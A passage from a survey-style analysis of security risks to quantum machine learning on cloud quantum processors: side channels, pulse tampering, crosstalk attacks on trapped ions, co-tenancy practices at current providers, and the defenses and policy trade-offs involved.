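Someone with access to the control electronics can learn about a circuit from the electronics' power use, without relying on crosstalk. Different types of gates produce pulses of different lengths and strengths, which affect how much power the electronics use. Xu and colleagues examined this risk for quantum computer controllers in 2023.

In *An End-to-End Multi-Stage Kill-Chain Attack on Quantum Neural Networks*, Brügmann, Herr and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to a quantum model on a trapped-ion processor from Alpine Quantum Technologies (AQT). They had no real power traces, so they simulated them. In the simulation, a single-qubit rotation produced a 10-microsecond pulse and a two-qubit gate produced a 200-microsecond pulse, each followed by 2 microseconds of idle time. They compared the victim's trace with those of 24 candidate circuits, each with four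 or eight qubits, two to eight layers, and one of three patterns of entangling gates.

Brügmann and colleagues first compared durations, which reduced the 24 candidates to three, all with the correct four qubits and four layers. They then compared pulse strength over time to choose among the three patterns. It is unclear why the first step also excluded eight-qubit circuits with two layers, since these have the same number of rotations and entangling gates and should take equally long under the stated timing rules. A real attacker also couldn't count on the victim's design being among the candidates, as it was here.

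In this simulation, the height of a pulse is proportional to the rotation angle, so an attacker who knew the scale for each qubit could read some of the angles directly from the power trace. However, the processor carries out R_Z rotations by adjusting the phase of later pulses, which doesn't show up in the trace. In the victim model, 32 of the 48 rotations that encode data are R_Z rotations. The other 16 angles combine the input with trained parameters, so the attacker would have to separate the two.

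An attacker with only a job log could use the running time, which increases with the number of layers. In the simulated AQT circuits, two extra layers add eight two-qubit gates and about 1.6 seconds per 1,000 shots. The difference would be much smaller on a superconducting processor, whose gates typically take less than a microsecond. But Debus and colleagues note that researchers have successfully tested a timing attack on IBM hardware.

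Debus and colleagues suggest random delays, shielding, and randomized control pulses as defenses. Random delays are the weakest of these if the same circuit runs often, as it does during training, because the attacker can average out the delays. Padding every job to a standard length would avoid that problem but use more processor time.

### Pulses that don't match their gates

A user with low-level control can attach a custom pulse to a gate, so the circuit may list an ordinary rotation while the pulse does something else. For example, if a pulse in the one-qubit model is 20% too strong, an input of 1.40 produces a rotation of 1.68. The output changes from 0.17 to −0.11, and the model predicts the wrong class. An equivalence check that compares only the listed gates would not detect the change, because those gates are identical.

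Xu and colleagues studied when a user could detect such attacks. Their targets included quantum neural networks, Grover's algorithm and teleportation, a procedure for transferring a quantum state. According to *Crosstalk In Contemporary Quantum Devices*, some of the attacks use a gate that appears to act on only one qubit but affects others through crosstalk. The errors can look like ordinary crosstalk, so it is hard to prove that someone caused them deliberately.

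The user can test a suspicious gate on its own. If the qubit starts in 0, measuring it after a correct rotation by 1.40 radians gives 1 in about 41% of shots, compared with 55% after the altered rotation, so 200 shots would usually reveal the difference. The test has to use the same pulse as the model, and a dishonest provider could run the correct pulse only during the test. *Pulse-to-Circuit Characterization of Stealthy Crosstalk Attack on Multi-Tenant Superconducting Quantum Hardware* (2025) instead reconstructs the effect of an attack as an equivalent circuit and proposes looking for the attack's signature.

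### Ion traps and targeted errors

In trapped-ion computers, each qubit is an ion, a charged atom controlled by lasers. Some designs keep the ions in several traps and move them when a gate involves ions in different traps. Each move can add energy to the ions' motion and make later gates less accurate. A user who shares the computer can therefore make other users' circuits less accurate by submitting a circuit that forces repeated moves. Franco and colleagues list this attack alongside crosstalk and mention padding qubits as a defense. A provider could also limit the number of moves per job.

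Forcing moves makes results less reliable but doesn't push them toward a particular error. In July 2025, Debus and colleagues observed that the noise attacks proposed by then mostly degraded performance and did not aim to change a classification. A year later, Brügmann and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the earlier analysis, reported an attack on AQT's trapped-ion hardware that did aim to change one.

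The victim was a four-qubit model for the simple symbols that Wendlinger and colleagues had used. It compressed each image to 16 features and encoded each of them three times. Its test accuracy in a noiseless simulation was 87.5%. The attack has three steps:

1. Find out when the circuit encodes each feature, using the power trace.
2. Calculate a small change in the rotation angles that alters the prediction, using PGD on the known model.
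3. Produce that change by driving neighboring ions at the right moments.

The third step works because a laser beam aimed at one ion also spills onto the next. In AQT's processor, single-qubit rotations cause this crosstalk, except for R_Z rotations, which use no laser pulse. The attack therefore changes only the 16 encoding angles in R_Y gates. It alters one of the three copies of each feature, which an attacker who edited the data could not do without altering the others.

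Brügmann and colleagues estimated that an ion turns by about 1% of the angle applied to its neighbor. To turn a victim's ion by Δθ, the attacker rotates the ions on both sides by

γ = Δθ / (2 × 0.01)

A change of 0.1 radians needs a rotation of 5 radians on each neighbor. One pulse can rotate a qubit by at most π, so this change takes two pulses per neighbor, and a change of 1 radian takes 16. The victim's circuit keeps running during the attack, so the pulses have the intended effect only if they fit before the next gate on the victim's qubit.

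The 1% estimate comes from counting how often a neighboring ion flipped from 0 to 1. On one of the central ions, the estimated angle grew in proportion to the applied angle, as expected if the crosstalk is a steady rotation rather than a series of random errors. The attacker also needs to know the axis and direction of the rotation, which these counts don't measure. For the smallest applied angle, the estimates were 7% to 20%, but they correspond to flips in about 0.1% of shots or fewer, which ordinary readout errors could explain.

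The victim's qubits were on ions 3, 5, 7 and 9, with the attacker's ions between and around them. In this layout, driving ions 4 and 6 to rotate ion 5 also rotates ions 3 and 7 by half as much. An attacker could compensate for this side effect by calculating all five driving angles together, but the published method treats each target separately.

This work shows that an attacker can use crosstalk to target a model's decision instead of just adding noise. The PGD step is untargeted, so it doesn't let the attacker choose which wrong label the model outputs. The attacker also needs the trained model, precise timing, and ions on both sides of the victim's. A provider could prevent most of the attack by giving each customer a contiguous block of ions, so that only the ions at the ends are next to another customer's. Leaving one ion unused at each end would protect those too, to the extent that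 crosstalk is limited to nearest neighbors.

### Screening circuits and separating customers

Providers can also look for suspicious circuits before running them. Deshpande and colleagues developed a scanner that represents each circuit as a graph and searches it for known attack patterns. It found every malicious circuit they tested, with one false alarm. Each check took about 250 seconds on an ordinary processor. Computing one gradient of a model with 100 rotation angles uses 200 circuits, which would take about 14 hours to check separately. But these circuits differ only in their rotation angles, so checking their shared structure once could be enough.

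Such a scanner can't detect a harmful custom pulse if it examines only gates. *Context Switching for Secure Multi-programming of Near-Term Quantum Computers* (2025) also warns that attackers can disguise crosstalk attacks as ordinary programs. Strict rules would cause false alarms, since a legitimate amplitude-encoded model may contain hundreds of CNOTs.

Kang and colleagues detect attacks while the circuit is running. They place qubits in a state especially sensitive to crosstalk and discard the shots in which those qubits show a disturbance. This protects the remaining results, but an attacker who disturbs every shot can still stop the victim from getting an answer.

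Context switching limits the damage by dividing a job's shots among batches with different neighbors. If the attacker shares the processor for only one batch in ten, an output of 0.17 keeps its sign even if the attacker forces that batch's output to −1. An output closer to zero could still change sign. Comparing the batches would also reveal the unusual one.

Moving customers' jobs around can also help on neutral-atom devices, which hold uncharged atoms in an array and use their natural interactions to imitate physical systems. When Sharma and colleagues simulated these devices, running two jobs close together lowered the victim's fidelity to about 0.875. A defense that keeps changing the target's position raised it to 0.995.

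A scheduler could also measure which circuits disturb each other and keep them apart. *Toward Secure Multitenant Quantum Computing* (2026) identifies some circuits that harm almost any neighbor and others that are unusually sensitive. An attacker could use the sensitive ones to spy on a neighbor, because their results change with the neighbor's activity. For some pairs, the effect of crosstalk was statistically indistinguishable from the machine's normal variation. The study tested only a few circuits, and a provider would have to repeat the measurements on processors whose crosstalk behaves differently.

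## Whether today's quantum services meet the attackers' assumptions

Co-tenant attacks require the attacker and victim to share a chip, and some of the strongest also require custom control pulses. The large commercial services appear to run one job at a time on each chip. IBM, on whose processors much of the evidence was gathered, withdrew pulse control in 2025. Attackers who supply data, send queries or work for the provider need neither a shared chip nor pulse control.

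### Sharing a processor

Nowmi and colleagues describe IBM Quantum, Amazon Braket and Microsoft's Azure Quantum as multi-tenant platforms. Customers share the accounts system and the queue, but usually not the chip. *Quantum Virtual Machines* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that cloud services run programs one at a time, so even a small program occupies the whole machine.

IBM states in its 2025 documentation that a quantum processor runs only one job at a time, although up to five jobs can go through classical processing in parallel. Elsewhere, IBM warns that batch jobs "might run in parallel with other users' jobs" if the processor has enough capacity. This probably refers to the classical processing, but the wording is ambiguous. Customers who want certainty can open a session, which IBM says gives them total access to the machine. On Amazon Braket, AWS queues each task until the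 device is available and also sells exclusive access in one-hour blocks.

One university service now runs different users' circuits together. The University of Osaka announced in June, in *World-first cloud service makes full use of quantum computing capacity* (2026), that its scheduler picks jobs from the queue and fits them together on a 64-qubit chip. The university is offering the service to members of a research consortium. In a test with 110 two-qubit jobs on an 11-qubit chip, the scheduler raised throughput about 3.76 times. The announcement covers efficiency and fairness to users who have waited longest, but not attacks by users sharing the chip. Separating circuits with buffer qubits for protection would reduce the gain. If the 11 qubits formed a line, five two-qubit circuits would fit without gaps, but only three would fit with two buffer qubits between neighboring circuits.

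Customers could also share a chip without the provider arranging it. Tao and colleagues built HyperQ, a system that combines several users' compiled circuits into one large circuit and submits it to IBM as an ordinary job. A reseller using such a system would put several customers at once on a machine that officially serves one at a time. HyperQ places the circuits in separate regions of the chip, and in tests on a 127-qubit processor, programs gave results at least as accurate as when they ran alone. Those tests used ordinary programs, and a program designed to cause errors in the others would be a harder test.

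The incentive to share a quantum computer comes from idle qubits. The University of Osaka says that many research programs use only around 10 qubits, while all of IBM's current machines have more than 100. Faster processors could weaken this incentive by shortening queues. IBM reports that its Nighthawk r2 processors deliver up to 25 times the throughput of its Heron processors, partly because the default delay between shots fell from 250 microseconds to 1. Faster processors would also help attackers who need many shots. The 500 million shots that Li and colleagues' attacker needed for one image would take about 35 hours at 250 microseconds each, and about 1.4 hours at 25 times the speed.

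Some of the crosstalk evidence is also out of date. Tan and colleagues' pulse attacks and Campbell's map of crosstalk damage both used IBM's Eagle processors, which IBM had removed from its worldwide fleet by April 2026. IBM reports 25 times lower initialization error on Nighthawk r2 than on Heron, which should leave weaker traces for the next customer to read after a reset.

*How secure are quantum machine learning systems?*, a summary by the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, reports that deliberate crosstalk was highly effective on old chips but that modern devices are no longer vulnerable. It doesn't name the chips, so it is unclear whether Eagle counts as old or modern. Brügmann and colleagues' 2026 attack on trapped ions also shows that the conclusion about modern devices doesn't hold for every kind of current hardware.

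### Who still offers pulse control

IBM (2024) announced in November that it would remove pulse control from all its processors on 3 February 2025, and IBM's *Latest updates* confirms that it did so. IBM explained that most customers who used pulses wanted a type of gate that it had now built in, and said in a second announcement that it wanted to focus on higher-level services. An ordinary customer can therefore no longer run Tan and colleagues' attack on IBM's machines, and a downloaded circuit can no longer hide a custom pulse behind a normal-looking gate there.

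Other companies still let customers shape pulses. *Measuring Control-Plane Openness in Near-Term Quantum Computing* (Malarchick, 2026) graded 13 vendors on their public documentation as of 1 May 2026.

| What customers can control | Vendors |
|---|---|
| The shape of the pulses | IQM, Rigetti, Pasqal, QuEra, OQC, Xanadu |
| The device's own gates, but not the pulses | IonQ, Quantinuum |
| Only standard circuits, or no public access | IBM, Google, Atom Computing, PsiQuantum |
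| Unclear | ORCA Computing |

These grades come from a single author and should be read with some caution. Malarchick had an AI assistant regrade 70 entries, covering pulse access and five other kinds of openness, without showing it the original grades. The new grades matched the originals on 29 entries and differed on 6, and the assistant found too little in the cited pages to grade the other 35. Xanadu's grade remains disputed because it is unclear what counts as a pulse on a machine that computes with light. OQC's grade relies on access through Amazon Braket, but AWS now lists only IonQ, IQM, QuEra and Rigetti as hardware vendors.

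The grades for the larger superconducting vendors are easier to confirm. IQM (2026) documents a library that turns circuits into pulse-level instructions, and AWS's *Amazon Braket FAQs* describes pulse control as a tool for studying noise and crosstalk.

Pulse control endangers other customers mainly when they share the chip. A Rigetti customer can design a harmful pulse, but if the device runs one task at a time, there is no neighboring circuit to disturb. Removing pulse access does not make sharing safe, because CNOT attacks use standard gates and the attack by Brügmann and colleagues drives neighboring ions with ordinary rotations.

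### Who compiles the circuit and who can read it

According to Tao and colleagues, users normally compile their circuits on their own computers, so they can check the result themselves. The provider still does part of the translation, however. IBM divides the work among a library on the customer's computer, a cloud service that schedules jobs, and an execution environment at the quantum computer that turns them into hardware operations. In January 2026, IBM added a mode in which the customer specifies what to randomize and IBM generates the circuit variants on its side. Averaging over the variants can reduce errors, but in this mode the customer no longer submits the exact circuits that run, so checking the submitted circuit covers less of the process.

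Since August 2026, IBM has also let customers see a timeline of a job's gates and their durations, along with the device's calibration data from around the time of the job. A customer could use the timeline to spot gates that a faulty compiler had added. It offers less protection against a dishonest provider, because the provider produces the timeline.

On Amazon Braket, the companies that operate the processors receive the circuit but not the customer's account information. AWS says that it encrypts data in transit and at rest, forbids these companies to store circuits or use them for other purposes, and has their security audited periodically. But the data has to be decrypted for processing, so an insider who broke the rules could still read an angle-encoded medical record from the gates, even without knowing which hospital had sent it. The insider could also compare several jobs from one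 customer to separate the trained angles from the data. Removing the account details makes this harder but not impossible, because jobs from the same model have the same pattern of gates.

Ordinary software flaws affect these services too. IBM now rejects circuits saved in versions of its QPY file format older than 13, "for security reasons". The public vulnerability record CVE-2025-2000 describes a flaw in those versions that could let a malicious file run code on the computer that opened it, and exploiting it requires no knowledge of qubits.

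### How good the attacked models are

The incentive to attack a model depends on whether anyone relies on it. The table gives the accuracy, without any attack, of four of the models that Nowmi and colleagues trained on full datasets. All the quantum results come from nine-qubit simulations, and "noise" means depolarizing noise with a probability of 1% per gate.

| Model | Digits, no noise | Digits, noise | Malware, no noise | Malware, noise |
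|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle encoding, 2 layers | 66.0% | 59.2% | 49.8% | 47.0% |
| Angle encoding, 10 layers | 83.6% | 23.6% | 54.8% | 4.9% |
| Amplitude encoding, 50 layers | 92.6% | 9.7% | 67.0% | 4.8% |
| Classical network | 96.6% | not applicable | 95.9% | not applicable |

On malware, the best quantum model is 29 percentage points less accurate than the classical network, and under noise it does no better than guessing on either malware or digits. The two-layer angle-encoded model tolerates noise much better, but it misclassifies a third of the digits even without noise. An owner choosing by accuracy would use the classical network for both tasks.

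The simulated noise is worse than the noise on the best current chips. IBM gives a median two-qubit error rate of 0.117% for its Heron r3 processor, about a ninth of the simulated rate. If the 50-layer model needs 1,400 two-qubit gates (about 500 for the encoding and 18 for each layer), less than a millionth of the signal remains at an error rate of 1%, compared with about a fifth at 0.117%. These estimates leave out SWAP gates and other errors. A fifth of the signal might be enough for useful predictions if the owner took about 25 times as many shots and retrained the final classical layer for the weaker signal. The collapse to 10% in the simulation therefore doesn't establish how the model would perform on a Heron processor.

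In the attack experiments described so far, researchers built the victim models themselves, so a successful attack does not show that anyone relied on such a model. Companies do run trials. In September 2025, HSBC and IBM reported that predictions of whether a bond trade would be filled at the quoted price improved by up to 34% when they processed the data on a Heron quantum processor. The test used past trading data, so tampering could have distorted the study but not changed a live trade. IBM also quotes a Boeing manager who describes seven years of quantum demonstrations that help the company choose valuable uses. A demonstration can be worth sabotaging or copying, but it gives an attacker much less power than a model that approves loans or screens patients.

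### Models small enough to simulate

A nine-qubit state has 512 amplitudes, which any laptop can store. Twenty qubits, the size of the largest attacked model described earlier, need about 17 megabytes, and 30 qubits need about 17 gigabytes. Fifty qubits would need 18 petabytes if the computer stored every amplitude.

The owner of a small model can therefore run it on an ordinary computer, which avoids device noise and involves no co-tenant, provider or quantum control system. Attackers could still poison data, alter inputs or copy the model through queries, as they could with any classical model. For a hospital with a nine-qubit classifier, running it in-house would be a simpler defense than any of the circuit-hiding methods.

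Renting a quantum processor makes more sense for models too large to simulate, but researchers have hardly tested attacks on such models. Results from nine qubits may not carry over, because larger models could be harder to train, have smaller gradients, or need different circuits.

Counting qubits alone can overstate how hard a model is to simulate. In *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* (2023), Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues argue that many circuits avoid barren plateaus only because their computation stays within a small part of the full space of states, which a classical computer can track. For example, matchgate circuits, a restricted family, can have a dynamical Lie algebra of dimension n(2n − 1) for n qubits. With 100 qubits, a classical computer would track 19,900 numbers instead of about 10³⁰ amplitudes, and it could calculate suitable outputs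 if it had the corresponding values for the encoded input. Sometimes a quantum processor has to measure those values first, but training can then run on a classical computer.

If this applies to most trainable models, attackers who know the circuit can also calculate gradients with little computation, and shot noise will not protect the model. The owner would need the quantum service only to collect the initial measurements, so hardware attacks would have less time to affect the model.

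Cerezo and colleagues don't claim to have proved this for every circuit, and they allow for exceptions, such as carefully chosen starting angles that make an otherwise untrainable circuit trainable. A classical simulation can also be efficient in theory but too slow in practice. In *On the relation between trainability and dequantization of variational quantum learning models*, Gil-Fuster, Gyurik and colleagues (2024) construct trainable models that no efficient classical method can reproduce, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard. They leave open whether such models would be useful. If useful ones exist, attacks on quantum services would matter most for those models, and the experiments on small circuits provide little evidence about them.

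### How attacks could combine

An attack may take more than one step. Debus and colleagues adapt the kill chain, a model from conventional cybersecurity that divides an attack into stages so that defenders can interrupt it early. The table shows how an attacker might move through the five stages of their version with ordinary access, or with access to the provider's hardware or software.

| Stage | Using data and queries | Using hardware or the provider's systems |
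|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Study the service's answers | Read power, timing or crosstalk traces |
| Initial access | Contribute training samples | Get a job scheduled beside the victim's |
| Model access or manipulation | Train a substitute and craft inputs on it | Insert gates or disturb qubits |
| Persistence | Leave a backdoor in the trained angles | Leave a change in the compiler or calibration |
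| Exfiltration or impact | Keep the copy, or trigger the backdoor | Steal the circuit, or cause wrong answers |

Attackers can skip stages. For example, someone who only wants a copy of the model doesn't need a backdoor. For each technique, Debus and colleagues record who could carry it out, what that person must already have, which part of the system it affects and what might stop it. If an attacker must know the circuit's structure to insert malicious gates, hiding that structure would prevent the tampering.

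Some attack chains make little sense if one person must meet all the conditions. In the attack by Brügmann and colleagues, the attacker reads the control electronics' power use to time the crosstalk. Anyone with that much access may be able to alter the victim's pulses directly, without renting neighboring ions. The chain is more plausible if the attacker can only observe the power use or buys the power traces from an insider.

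Attacks through data and queries don't require customers to share a chip. For example, an attacker could plant a backdoor through contributed data and trigger it later as a customer. This attack requires a training set that accepts outside contributions and a prediction service open to customers, both of which are common in classical machine learning.

In 2025, Debus and colleagues found that many attack papers lacked a formal threat model and that the field needed working demonstrations of multi-stage attacks. Brügmann and colleagues later met part of that need by testing crosstalk on real ions, but they simulated the power traces.

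### What official studies have found

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) commissioned and published a study of these risks, *Security Aspects of Quantum Machine Learning (SecQML)* (Franco, Sakhnenko and colleagues, 2025). Its authors, from Fraunhofer IKS, the companies adesso and Quantagonia, and the BSI, reviewed earlier work and ran their own experiments on encodings, noise attacks, compilation and readout.

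In its summary of the results, Fraunhofer IKS ranks the dangers differently from much of the attack literature. The team found that modern chips resisted crosstalk, but that inserting gates during compilation was a powerful attack on several types of model. Tampering with readout also caused considerable disruption. Some encodings were more robust than others, and adversarial training helped somewhat.

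Parity checking, a common way to detect errors, worked against the inserted gates. It tests whether a group of qubits contains an even or odd number of 1s. If the number should be even, a malicious gate that flips one qubit makes it odd, and the check detects the change. A gate that flips two qubits in the group would pass the check, and an attacker who controls the compiler might remove the check.

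The summary also warns that quantum models become more vulnerable to altered inputs as they grow. This warning is based on the argument about random quantum states. Liao and colleagues showed that the argument in that form does not apply to realistic data, so the warning is a weaker basis for policy than the compilation results.

The BSI also funded the work by Debus and colleagues, two of whom work there. Both projects are research that the agency took part in, and neither is a warning about attacks in progress. Debus and colleagues drew their five stages from published research, not investigations of real break-ins.

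Even if no incidents had been reported, that would be weak evidence that none had happened, because Rahman and colleagues describe missing execution logs and an attack is easy to mistake for device noise. Copying a model through queries does not change its accuracy, so the owner would have to notice an unusual pattern of requests.

### Acting now or waiting

The case for delaying defenses is strongest for co-tenant attacks. The attacker needs a service that shares chips, a position near the victim and a victim whose model is worth attacking. Hardware is also changing fast enough to make defenses obsolete. Debus and colleagues note that quantum error correction might hide the disturbances that crosstalk causes. A company may spend heavily on protecting a trial model from co-tenants even though its provider's service isn't vulnerable to these attacks.

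Nowmi and colleagues argue for acting early, because experiments have already shown that some attacks are feasible without owning a quantum computer. The University of Osaka's scheduler belongs to an open-source system that other services can install, so sharing could spread before providers agree on rules for isolation. Adding a minimum distance between customers' qubits is easier while a scheduler is new than after customers rely on the extra capacity. Error correction may not remove the need for such rules, because it usually relies on errors on different qubits being largely independent, and Debus and colleagues warn that attackers could target that assumption.

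Stolen data is a more immediate reason to act. If an insider saves a circuit containing a patient's record today, better isolation in five years won't make that record private again. Owners can reduce this risk by simulating small models on their own computers and keeping sensitive records out of hardware trials.
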